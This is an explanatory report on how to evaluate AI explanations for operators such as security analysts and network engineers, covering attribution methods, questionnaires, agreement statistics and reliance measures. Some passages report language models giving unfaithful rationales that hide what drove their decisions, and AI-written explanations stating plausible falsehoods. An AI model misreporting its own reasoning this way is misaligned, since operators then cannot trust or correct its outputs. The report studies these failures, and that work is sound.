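# Measuring whether explanations of AI outputs help the people who operate systems

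## What operators are shown and what could count as help

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the part of AI research that develops ways to give people reasons for a model's output, or at least some information about it. According to Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, it became a distinct field after 2016, when the US defence research agency DARPA started a programme aimed mainly at users' trust. Many of the people who now see explanations at work are operators, who run or administer a technical system and act on an AI system's output. Their screens show an alert or a forecast, along with some content about why the AI system produced it. *How to explain it to data scientists?* (Degen, Min and Nagaraja, 2025) uses the word "explanation" for any such addition to an outcome. In that broad sense, a bar chart, a sentence or an old incident report can be an explanation,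 whether or not it helps anyone.

### Who the operators are

Security analysts work in a security operations centre, the unit that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Most centres divide the work among three tiers, which Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) describe in *Too Much to Trust?*. Tier-1 analysts check each alert, judge how serious it is, and either close it or escalate it. Tier-2 analysts investigate the escalated cases, matching records from several systems to find out what happened and which machines were affected. Tier-3 analysts hunt for hidden attacks, do forensic work and refine the detection rules. Tier-1 analysts have the least time. Rastogi and colleagues cite an average of 3,832 alerts a day per centre, of which analysts ignore 62%.

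A tier-1 analyst can do more harm by closing an alert about a real attack than by escalating harmless activity, which wastes a colleague's time. The attack can then proceed unseen because, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, a closed alert may get no further review.

Optical network engineers face a similar choice when a model predicts that a proposed path of light through the fibre won't carry a good enough signal, but the path looks fine by ordinary engineering rules. The engineer must decide whether the model has found a subtle pattern or made an error. In *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks*, Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) designed their explanations around that decision to accept or override the model's prediction.

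On-call engineers restore cloud services when they fail, at any hour. They used to rely mainly on static troubleshooting guides, and *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) describes a move towards AI agents that look for the root cause and sometimes carry out the repair. Control-room staff run power grids, refineries and other plants, and must make decisions too quickly to read a long explanation. Fraud analysts at banks hold or release a payment while the customer waits. Few of these people built the model they use, and most have other evidence to consult, such as logs, procedures and colleagues.

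### One alert, explained four ways

In an invented example, someone fails eleven times, just after two in the morning, to log in to a company's remote-access network with an accounts clerk's account. The attempts come from an internet address the account has never used. The twelfth attempt succeeds, with a valid code from the clerk's phone. Nine minutes later the same session copies 4.2 gigabytes from a file server to an outside storage service. A detection model scores the episode 0.91. The average for all activity is 0.05, and any score above 0.50 raises an alert. This could be a thief with the clerk's password, or it could be the clerk, who is travelling, mistyped the password and is copying files before a deadline. A tier-1 analyst has to close the alert or escalate it.

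With no explanation, the analyst sees a time, an account name, some addresses and the score. *PROVEX* (2025), a system that explains intrusion alerts, starts from a similarly bare alert and adds a short list of suspicious events with the reason for each. The common alternative is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how far it pushed the output up or down:

| Input | Effect on the score |
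|---|---|
| Starting point: average for all activity | 0.05 |
| Eleven failed logins before the success | +0.31 |
| 4.2 gigabytes sent outside | +0.27 |
| Address new to this account | +0.22 |
| Time of night | +0.09 |
| Valid code from the clerk's phone | −0.03 |
| Model's score | 0.91 |

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method that produces numbers like these. SHAP starts from the average output, reveals the inputs one at a time and measures how much each changes the expected output. Since the order matters, it averages these changes over all orders. Suppose a simpler model used only the failed logins and the transfer, and scored 0.05 with neither known, 0.15 with the logins alone, 0.25 with the transfer alone and 0.75 with both. The logins add 0.10 if revealed first and 0.50 if revealed second, so their SHAP value is the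 average, 0.30. The transfer's value, calculated the same way, is 0.40. The two values and the starting 0.05 add up to 0.75.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of numbers has this adding-up property together with two other reasonable ones, but the proof assumes a rule for what the model outputs when an input is "not known". The rule could, for example, average over all past activity, or only over activity that resembles this alert in the inputs already revealed. These two rules can give different numbers for the same alert, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that SHAP's uniqueness result leaves this consequential choice open.

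LIME, the other usual method, makes many altered copies of the case, with some inputs switched off, and records the model's output for each (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). It then fits a much simpler model to those results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. For the clerk's alert, the analyst would see a few inputs with weights, which need not add up to 0.91. The list describes only how the model behaves near this alert, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that it may be unfaithful if the model's behaviour is too irregular even there.

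A counterfactual explanation tells the analyst what would have to differ in the input for the output to change. For example, it might read, "Had the login come from an address this account had used before, the score would have been 0.38 and there would have been no alert." (The drop is larger than the 0.22 in the table because SHAP averages the address's effect over the different orders in which inputs can be added, while the counterfactual changes only the address and keeps all the other inputs in place.) *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, considers counterfactuals particularly suited to this work because they suggest what to investigate. Here the analyst might check whether the clerk is abroad. However, the counterfactual only describes how the model's output would change, and a familiar address would not make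 the transfer innocent.

The system could instead retrieve a similar past case: "3 March: nine failed logins, success from a new address, 3.8 gigabytes sent out. Finding: stolen password. Response: account locked, server isolated." An analyst can understand this immediately, and it includes a tested response. But if the system searches for the case only after the model has scored the alert, the case did not affect the score, and its resemblance to the new alert may be superficial.

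Lastly, a language model could write a paragraph:

> This account is very likely compromised. After eleven failed attempts from an unfamiliar address, an intruder guessed the password and copied 4.2 gigabytes to an outside service. The intruder also got past the phone check, which makes the case more serious. I recommend locking the account and escalating the case.

Most readers would find this the easiest of the four. It also contradicts the table, in which the valid phone code counted slightly against an attack.

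### When a language model writes the explanation

Mistakes like the one about the phone code are common. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models turn SHAP values into prose for people a model had rejected for credit, promotion or law school, or assigned to remedial classes. The best of the five stated the direction of an input's influence correctly 98.6% of the time, and the worst 71.2%. In 86% of the errors, the text presented an input that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome. They call these statements plausible falsehoods. One small model made this error about short work experience in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with commitment.

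None of those readers were operators, and results in networking have been better. In work on optical networks, Rezaei and colleagues gave a language model SHAP values and figures for how pairs of inputs interact, and two experts judged 97.5% of its texts correct. Texts like these translate SHAP values into prose, so anyone with the SHAP table can check them against it.

That check disappears when the same language model makes the judgement and explains it. Tsegai and colleagues study agents that search the logs, decide whether to close or escalate an alert, and can state a rationale for an analyst to inspect and override. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collect evidence that a model's stated rationale often does not report what produced its decision. In one experiment they review, researchers put a suggested answer in the question. The models usually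 adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues note an objection that tests of this type can overstate the problem. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which change to a text would alter their own decision, and larger models more often named a change that did. It still concludes that such answers are useful evidence about behaviour but not a direct view of the model's reasoning.

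A rationale can be accurate and still mislead an analyst. In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, four of five agent designs dismissed at least 88% of the real attacks for which their searches had returned no records. "No related activity found" would accurately describe the reason for such a decision, but an analyst would also need to know what the agent had searched for.

### Clear, relevant, actionable

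Three of the terms researchers use for what makes an explanation good are easy to confuse. Clarity is how easily the operator understands the explanation. Relevance is how much of the information needed for the operator's current task it contains. Actionability is how well it enables the operator to choose a next step.

Suppose the clerk's alert came with this sentence: "The system raised this alert because the account behaved very differently from normal." The sentence is clear, but it is not relevant. Every alert in the queue is there because something was odd, and the analyst needs to know whether the odd behaviour points to a thief or a traveller. The sentence also does not help the analyst choose between closing the alert, ringing the clerk and locking the account.

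The attribution table does better on relevance because the decision depends on the facts it lists, namely the failed logins, the new address and the transfer. It would be much less clear with the column names a real model might use, such as "auth_fail_5m" and "geo_novelty". It also leaves the reader to work out the next step. That may be a serious gap for a tier-1 analyst, but a tier-3 analyst who wants to adjust the detection rule might need exactly these numbers. Relevance therefore depends on the task as well as the explanation. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026) separates two such tasks, confirming that an alert is right and repairing the damage afterwards, and the second requires knowing how the intruder got in.

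Whether an explanation is actionable depends on what the operator can change. *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026) argues that operators of mobile networks need to see which settings to adjust when a forecast worsens, such as power or routing, and that a general ranking of inputs often does not show this. Security practitioners ask for something similar in written reports. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), Okada, Oba and Yanai drew up criteria from interviews with fifteen practitioners, including a clear bottom line, concrete and prioritised next actions, and a level of detail that fits the reader's role.

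*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, counting an action only if the person would not have taken it without the explanation. By that standard, an explanation that leads an analyst to escalate an alert does not count as help if the analyst would have escalated it anyway.

None of the three words implies fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. The language model's paragraph about the clerk is clear, largely relevant and actionable, but one sentence in it is unfaithful. It is not obvious whether this matters to the analyst, because an intruder who has got past a phone check may well be more dangerous, so the sentence could be right about the attack even if it misdescribes the model's computation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless argues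 that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The risk is real for an analyst who uses the paragraph to judge whether to believe the model in this case.

### Three levels of evaluation

Most discussions of how to test explanations go back to a scheme in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). The scheme sorts evaluations by how closely they reproduce the real situation.

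Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing their real task, or a close simulation of it. For the clerk's alert, one group of working analysts would handle a queue of alerts with the explanation and another without it, and the researchers would count how many attacks each group caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how much an explanation written by a person, such as a senior colleague, would have helped. They regard good results from such studies as strong evidence but acknowledge that the studies take a lot of time and effort.

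In human-grounded evaluation, people without special training do a simplified task. For example, they might choose the better of two explanations. In another task, called forward simulation, they see the clerk's login records and the explanation and predict whether the model raised an alert. The correct answer is whatever the model did, even if the model was wrong, so a participant can score perfectly without being able to tell an attack from a business trip.

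In functionally grounded evaluation, a program calculates a score from the model and the data, without human participants. For example, it may count how many inputs the explanation mentions. This is inexpensive and repeatable. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the type of explanation works, or while a method was still immature.

Many studies fall between these levels. The two experts who rated the optical-network texts were senior researchers experienced in explainable AI, and they read the texts outside any live decision. The engineer who supervises such decisions is typically not an AI specialist, as Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-Grounded Evaluation of Large Language Models for Optical Network Automation*. The experts' ratings are good evidence that the texts match the SHAP values, but much weaker evidence that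 an engineer would override the mistaken rejections.

### Three views of what counts as help

Researchers choose different tests because they disagree about what counts as help. Some ask the operators, usually by questionnaire, reasoning that the people doing the job know best what it requires and will ignore what they find useless. Others measure whether operators reach the right decision, how long they take, and whether they accept the AI's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Still others score the explanation itself, mostly for fidelity, since a false account of the model is a poor basis for judging it, even if people like it. The analysts would probably like the paragraph about the clerk, but it would probably score lower on fidelity, and only a trial with real alerts could show how it affects their decisions.

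The choice among the three kinds of measure matters because they may not agree. Researchers disagree over whether explanations improve operators' decisions compared with showing the AI's output alone, and over whether good ratings or good computed scores predict such an improvement. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies that found inconsistent results for trust, usability, understanding and task performance. To make results easier to compare, some researchers propose a common benchmark with a fixed set of cases, procedures and measures. Others propose a separate framework for each domain, because a tier-1 analyst with a queue of alerts and an engineer with one rejected light path may need different things from an explanation.

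## The first view: ask the operators

A busy analyst will soon stop reading a panel that is confusing or irrelevant, even if it is accurate. Operators also know things about the job that researchers don't, such as which log is usually enough to settle a case and what the next shift needs from the notes. Researchers who rely on ratings and interviews want to use that knowledge.

They also make the practical argument that experts are scarce. In *An operational framework for guiding human evaluation in Explainable and Trustworthy AI*, Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral (2023) point out that researchers can recruit ordinary users in large numbers online, but not domain experts. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) describe an assistant that suggests which information to consult about a security alert. They trained it on simulated analysts and tested it on 13 people who did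 not work in security, citing the difficulty of recruiting real analysts.

Suppose a team can get eight analysts, and each handles twenty alerts, two of them real attacks. That makes eight attacks with an explanation and eight without, so one lucky guess changes a detection rate by 12.5 percentage points. But the team can still learn from eight interviews that none of the analysts know what "geo_novelty" means.

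### Questionnaires about explanations

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues proposed two instruments in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) and updated them in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023). The Explanation Goodness Checklist has seven yes-or-no items, such as whether the explanation is detailed enough. It is filled in by researchers who did not build the system, not by operators. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale covers nearly the same topics, but users complete it after working with the system. They rate seven statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), including that they know how the tool works, that the explanation seems complete and that it is useful to their goals.

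To validate the satisfaction scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary. The usual summary of such votes is the content validity ratio:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Here N is the number of experts and n the number who call the statement essential. The ratio is 1 if all of them do and 0 if half do. Hoffman and colleagues also counted votes for "useful", which is more lenient, but the average among raters with doctorates was still only 0.43, below the critical value of 0.50 that they cite. They considered this reasonably high agreement. They dropped the statement about irrelevant details, the only one about material the reader does not need, because many raters found it confusing.

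They also reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. Alpha is high when people who rate one statement highly tend to rate the others highly too. For M statements,

α = M/(M − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of the total score)

If the ratings of two statements each have a variance of 1 and always rise and fall together, their total has a variance of 4 and alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/4) = 1. If ratings with the same variances are unrelated, their total has a variance of 2 and alpha is 0. A high alpha therefore shows that the statements have something in common, which could be understanding or general goodwill towards the tool.

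Finally, eight students and junior researchers rated good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. But the scale Hoffman and colleagues published has eight statements rated up to 5, so the highest possible total is 40. Either the participants used a longer version or the 42.75 figure is wrong. These results are weak support for using the scale with control-room staff.

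The System Causability Scale is an alternative from medicine. Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, define causability as how far an explanation gives a user causal understanding, effectively, efficiently and to the user's satisfaction. Users rate ten statements from 1 to 5, and the score is the total divided by 50. In the published example, one doctor's ratings of a heart-disease risk calculator added up to 43, for a score of 0.86. Since the lowest rating is 1, the lowest possible score is 0.20, and a user who is neutral on every statement scores it 0.60. Holzinger and colleagues warn that the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" may not equal the other steps, which makes adding the ratings questionable.

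One doctor's form illustrates the scoring but does not validate the scale. Researchers have nevertheless used the scale in other fields, including computer security, where *APOLLO* (2024) applied it to explanations in warnings about phishing emails. For an Italian version, Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, asked 15 experts which statements were necessary. To be kept, a statement needed a ratio of at least 0.49, which takes 12 votes out of 15. They removed the statement that most people would quickly learn to understand the explanations, which scored 0.08. To answer it, an operator has to guess about other people. They then had five students think aloud while completing the remaining nine statements, to check that the students understood the statements as intended.

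The XEQ scale has had the most thorough validation so far. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues designed it for systems that let users ask follow-up questions (*XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, 2024). They began with 40 statements, most of them from the scales above, and kept 18 after 13 experts reviewed them. Then 238 people rated either a good or a deliberately poor version of one of two systems, a chatbot that recommends courses or a tool for welfare applications. The good versions averaged 71 points out of 90 and the poor ones 58. Alpha was 0.96, and when 35 students repeated the exercise four weeks later, their two scores correlated at 0.76.

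Yet when Wijekoon and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which version a person had seen from their ratings, it was right only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scale can separate two designs when more than a hundred people rate each, but with six analysts per design, the averages could easily come out in the wrong order.

### Usability, workload and trust

Other questionnaires are about the whole system, or about the operator's state while using it. The best known is the System Usability Scale, or SUS, which John Brooke wrote in 1986. It has ten statements, alternately favourable and unfavourable. For a favourable statement, the scorer subtracts 1 from the rating. For an unfavourable one, the scorer subtracts the rating from 5. Each statement thus contributes 0 to 4 points, and multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100. An analyst might fill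 in the form for the alert screen like this (an invented example, with the statements shortened):

| Statement | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would like to use it often | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 2. Unnecessarily complex | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 3. Easy to use | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 4. Would need technical support | 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 5. Functions well integrated | 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 6. Too much inconsistency | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
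| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 8. Cumbersome | 3 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| 9. Felt confident using it | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 10. Had to learn a lot first | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Total | | 29 |

The score is 29 × 2.5 = 72.5. Holzinger and colleagues give 68 as the average score and caution that the score is not a percentage, though people often read it as one. HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), an entry in a university catalogue of questionnaires, notes that Brooke's original paper reported no test of reliability or validity. Later researchers supplied evidence of both, and Holzinger and colleagues describe the scale as very reliable.

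None of the ten statements mentions explanations, so the analyst could give the same 72.5 to a screen whose explanations were false. A good usability score also does not mean that people want to use the tool. In *Measuring the Usability and Quality of Explanations* (Alabi, Almangush and colleagues, 2022), 11 pathologists used a web tool that predicts the course of tongue cancer. Ten found it easy to use, but only six agreed that they would like to use it to manage cancer.

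The standard questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed from sixteen experiments on tasks ranging from simple mental exercises to flight simulation. After a task, operators rate its mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, each on a scale from 0 to 100. In the original procedure, they then compare the six factors in all fifteen possible pairs, picking the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A factor's weight is the number of times it was picked, and the score is the weighted average of the ratings. Many researchers skip the comparisons and use the unweighted average. Low workload is a good sign only if operators still do the work well, since an analyst who closes every alert without reading it would also report little effort.

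Trust scores need the same caution. Hoffman and colleagues reviewed the existing scales for trust in automation, including a widely used one from Jian and colleagues (2000), with statements such as "The system is deceptive" and "The system is dependable". They complained that its first four statements all seem to amount to the same question. Their own eight-statement scale borrows mainly from earlier ones, and they infer its reliability largely from that overlap. One of its statements is that the user can count on the tool "to be correct all the time". An operator who fully agreed would get a higher trust score but would be wrong about any real intrusion detector. *Measures for explainable AI* acknowledges that mistrust can be justified too, so a trust score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the AI system is right.

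### The gap in relevance and actionability

These instruments cover clarity well. The statement that the information was clear is one of only four, out of 18, that all 13 of Wijekoon and colleagues' experts considered relevant to the scale. The System Causability Scale has several statements about understanding, including one about understanding without support.

Relevance gets much less attention. The satisfaction scale's only item on it is whether the explanation is "useful to my goals". XEQ has a statement about whether the information suited the user's role, but the people who tested it were students and benefit claimants, not operators.

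Actionability has the weakest coverage. The goodness checklist defines "actionable" as helping the user know how to use the software. An explanation could do that for the clerk's alert and still leave the analyst unsure whether to ring the clerk or lock the account. XEQ comes closer with a statement about making more informed decisions. The 2018 satisfaction scale had a statement about judging when to trust the tool and when not to, which is close to what an operator must decide. The 2023 version omits it.

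Researchers who care about these qualities therefore mostly write their own items. For the clerk's alert, they might ask analysts to rate "The explanation contained the facts I needed to decide whether to escalate" and "After reading it, I knew what to check next". Such items fit the task better than those in the standard scales, but nobody knows whether two teams' versions measure the same thing. Clarity has the same problem, because many researchers write their own items for it too. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) found no standard questionnaire for how well people think they understand a system, and found that several studies relied on a single statement such as "I understand the algorithm".

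A person's rating of a specific quality may also reflect their general impression of the explanation. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated counterfactual explanations in 30 scenarios on several qualities, including feasibility, the quality closest to actionability. Most of the ratings tended to rise with overall satisfaction. Complexity was an exception by design. Its scale ran from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), with 0 as the ideal, and satisfied participants mostly gave ratings near 0. Items that ask operators about length or detail could use the same format, since an analyst can have too much detail as well as too little.

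### Experts rating one explanation at a time

A questionnaire at the end of a session measures the operator's overall opinion of the explanations, so to find the bad ones, researchers can have experts rate each explanation separately. A typical form asks for three ratings: whether the explanation is correct, whether it is in scope (it addresses the question and stays within the evidence), and how useful it is from 0 to 5. The numbers need descriptions, such as "would mislead me" for 0 and "I could act on this without looking anything up" for 5, because otherwise experts may give different scores to explanations they find equally useful.

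At least two experts should rate the same explanations independently, so that the researchers can see whether the results depend on who did the rating. The simplest check is the share of explanations on which they agree. This can look impressive for a bad reason. Suppose two security experts label 100 explanations (the numbers are invented):

| | Expert B: correct | Expert B: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
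| Expert A: correct | 95 | 2 |
| Expert A: incorrect | 2 | 1 |

They agree on 96 of the 100. But each expert called 97 explanations correct, and two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would also agree most of the time. Both would say "correct" in 0.97 × 0.97 = 94.09% of cases and "incorrect" in 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09%, which makes 94.18% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the experts actually filled:

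κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
= (0.96 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the experts had agreed that 48 explanations were correct and 48 were incorrect, with the same four disagreements, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.92.

Kappa is low because the experts agreed on only one of the five explanations that either of them thought faulty. This does not prove that they are careless, but those five cases are the ones that matter if the aim is to catch faulty explanations. Kappa is also unstable with so few such cases. It would have risen to 0.56 if expert A had agreed with B that just one of the disputed explanations was incorrect. Researchers should therefore publish all four counts and include enough faulty explanations to test whether the experts can spot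 them.

This matters for results like the one for optical networks, where two experts judged 97.5% of a language model's texts correct. Two raters labelling at random at that rate would agree on about 95% of the texts. A weighted kappa suits the 0-to-5 ratings better, because it treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 5.

### Think-aloud sessions and interviews

A low rating shows that something is wrong with an explanation but rarely shows what. In a think-aloud session, an operator works through a task and says whatever comes to mind, while the researcher records the session and mostly keeps quiet. *Measures for explainable AI* rates these sessions as a rich source of information about how people understand a system, but slow to transcribe and analyse. Talking may also interfere with urgent work, so an on-call engineer could instead watch a replay after the incident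 and describe how they had interpreted each screen.

Interviews let the researcher follow up on an answer, but the results depend heavily on the interviewer's skill. Interviews work well alongside questionnaires. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, domain experts completed an adapted System Causability Scale after each round of work with an AI agent. The researchers used the answers to choose detailed follow-up questions, so an expert who had marked "disagree" could explain what was missing.

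Researchers usually analyse the transcripts by thematic coding. They attach a short label, or code, to each relevant passage and group the codes into themes. Suppose one analyst says about the clerk's alert, "4.2 gigabytes, is that a lot for her?" and another says, "I'd want to see last month's logins." The codes might be "normal transfer size unknown" and "login history missing", under a theme about comparing the alert with the account's past. The designers now know what to add, which they could not have learned from two ratings of 2 for "sufficient detail". Often a second researcher codes some of the transcripts independently, and the two calculate kappa and discuss their disagreements before coding the rest.

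The themes show which problems exist, but not how common they are. Ten analysts from one company may have the same complaint because they all use the same badly configured tool.

### Satisfaction and understanding

Critics object that people can be satisfied with an explanation and still misunderstand the system, and *Measures for explainable AI* itself acknowledges this. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) cites an experiment in which people rated their understanding lower after taking a test of it. In the paper's own study, people were as satisfied with an AI agent whose explanations were empty as with one whose explanations improved their results.

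People who use the scales reply that they never meant satisfaction to be the only measure. Hoffman and colleagues treat it as one step in a longer process, in which a satisfying explanation should help the user understand how the AI system works, which should lead to appropriate trust and better performance. They propose separate measures for each step. This is a fair defence of the scale, but it doesn't justify studies that report only satisfaction.

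A second reply is that operators are better judges of explanations than the people in most experiments. Shymanski and colleagues recruited members of the public to choose when to claim a pension, a subject most of them knew little about. The researchers acknowledge evidence that ratings are more meaningful when they come from experts in the task. An experienced analyst would probably notice when an explanation only repeats the alert.

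An analyst can judge whether the language model's paragraph about the clerk contains the facts needed for the decision and suggests a sensible next step. But the analyst cannot tell from the paragraph that the phone code counted slightly against an attack, because that is a fact about the model that years of handling alerts do not reveal. Operators' ratings are therefore much better evidence of clarity and relevance than of fidelity.

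## The second view: measure what operators do

Security centres show explanations so that analysts will catch more attacks or waste less time. Researchers who measure behaviour therefore judge an explanation by how much it improves decisions, regardless of how highly analysts rate it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman make this argument most fully in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025). They object that researchers usually test explanations for properties such as fidelity or self-rated understanding, which are only weakly connected to what people use explanations for.

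Measuring decisions also lets a manager compare an explanation with other ways to spend the money, such as a more accurate model or another analyst on the night shift.

### Predicting the model's output

In forward simulation, people predict the model's output, and the score can be the share of correct predictions, as in *Rules or Weights?* (2026). But many explanations reveal that output. The SHAP table for the clerk's alert ends in 0.91, so anyone who sees it knows that the model raised an alert.

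Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, dealt with this by never explaining the cases they tested people on. Participants first studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. The gain between the two rounds measures the effect of the explanations. Hase and Bansal also chose cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, because otherwise participants who simply knew the right answers would have seemed to understand the model.

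They also ran a counterfactual simulation test, in which people see an input, the output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered input. The clerk, for example, might predict whether the model would still have raised the alert if the login had come from a familiar address. They tried five types of explanation on 32 students, and few clearly helped. LIME improved the accuracy of predictions by 11 percentage points on data about people's incomes, but by only 1 point on film reviews.

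*ConSim* (2025) uses language models as the participants to save money. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that this can measure the wrong thing. On several datasets, language models that saw only the task and the names of the possible answers, with no examples or explanations, scored above 0.7, mostly by solving the task themselves. When the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_1", the best-scoring "explanation" was one that revealed the hidden name.

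Even with human participants, the test does not check whether being able to predict the model helps an analyst recognise its false alarms.

### Accuracy, time and reliance

The more direct approach is to count correct decisions. Suppose an AI system recommends closing or escalating each of 100 alerts and is right on 80 of them. Because there are only two options, an analyst who rejects a wrong recommendation always makes the right decision. The invented results are:

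| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, out of 80 | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 64 + 12 = 76 | 76 + 4 = 80 |
| Under-reliance (right outputs rejected) | 16/80 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |
| Over-reliance (wrong outputs accepted) | 8/20 = 40% | 16/20 = 80% |

Accuracy rises by four points, but over-reliance doubles. Reporting only accuracy would make the explanations look like a success. The analysts also become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, with the gap between their acceptance rates for the two shrinking from 40 points to 15. They score better only because they agree more often with a system that is usually right. They make 80 correct decisions, no more than the AI alone would, so the centre could have been as accurate without anyone checking.

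The improvement also depends on how accurate the AI is. At these acceptance rates, operators who see explanations make 15 more correct decisions for every 100 right outputs and 40 fewer for every 100 wrong ones. Explanations therefore raise operators' accuracy only if the AI is right on more than about 73% of alerts. If it were right on 60%, explanations would lower their accuracy from 72% to 65%.

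Researchers usually compare the team with the human alone as well. If the team beats both the human alone and the AI alone, they describe this as complementary performance. Suppose the analysts first answer without seeing the AI's output and get 70 right, and then see the output and may change their minds. The same results now look different:

| First answer | AI's output | Alerts | Final decision follows AI, without explanations | Final decision follows AI, with explanations |
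|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | 6 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Without explanations, the analysts never abandoned a correct answer for a wrong output. The 8 wrong outputs they accepted matched wrong answers they had already given, so the AI did not cause the 40% over-reliance in the first table. With explanations, they abandoned 8 of 12 correct answers.

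Two newer measures use only the alerts on which a person's first answer and the AI disagree. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and theirs is wrong. It rises here from 6/22 (27%) to 18/22 (82%). Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when it is right and the AI's is wrong. It falls from 100% to 4/12 (33%). Real explanations can have this mixed effect. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than feature attributions did, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

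*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance and found little agreement on measures. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance and 10 relative AI reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, which doesn't measure whether they were right to agree. In 20 of the 22 studies, participants gave an answer before seeing the AI's output. That makes the second table possible, but most analysts see an alert and its score together, and having to think first may change how they treat the AI.

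*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the shortfall from the best possible score into two parts: the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the loss from following it on the wrong cases. On 92 of the 100 alerts, the analyst, the AI or both are right. If an ideal reasoner can tell from the records which one is right, the best possible score is 92. Without explanations, the analysts followed the AI on only 6 of the 34 disagreements, and it was right all 6 times, so their whole shortfall of 16 came from following it too rarely. With explanations, they followed it 26 times and fell short by 12. An ideal reasoner who had to follow it 26 times would have scored 88, so 4 of the 12 came from following it too often and 8 from following it on the wrong cases.

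The two losses call for different remedies. Guo, Wu and colleagues suggest that people who misjudge the AI's overall accuracy may just need to be told what it is. People who cannot tell its good outputs from its bad ones need better information about each case, or more reason to study it.

Time matters too. At a centre with 3,832 alerts a day, where analysts look at 38%, reading a twelve-second explanation for each alert they look at would take nearly five hours of analysts' time a day. But faster decisions aren't always better, since analysts can also save time by accepting everything.

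### Designing a fair comparison

To attribute a difference to the explanation, researchers need a control group that sees the same alerts and AI output without the explanation. If the control group has no AI, any improvement could come from the AI output rather than the explanation. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), a study of loan decisions, has the right kind of control group. That group gets only the AI's advice, and each of the other four groups gets the same advice with a different explanation interface.

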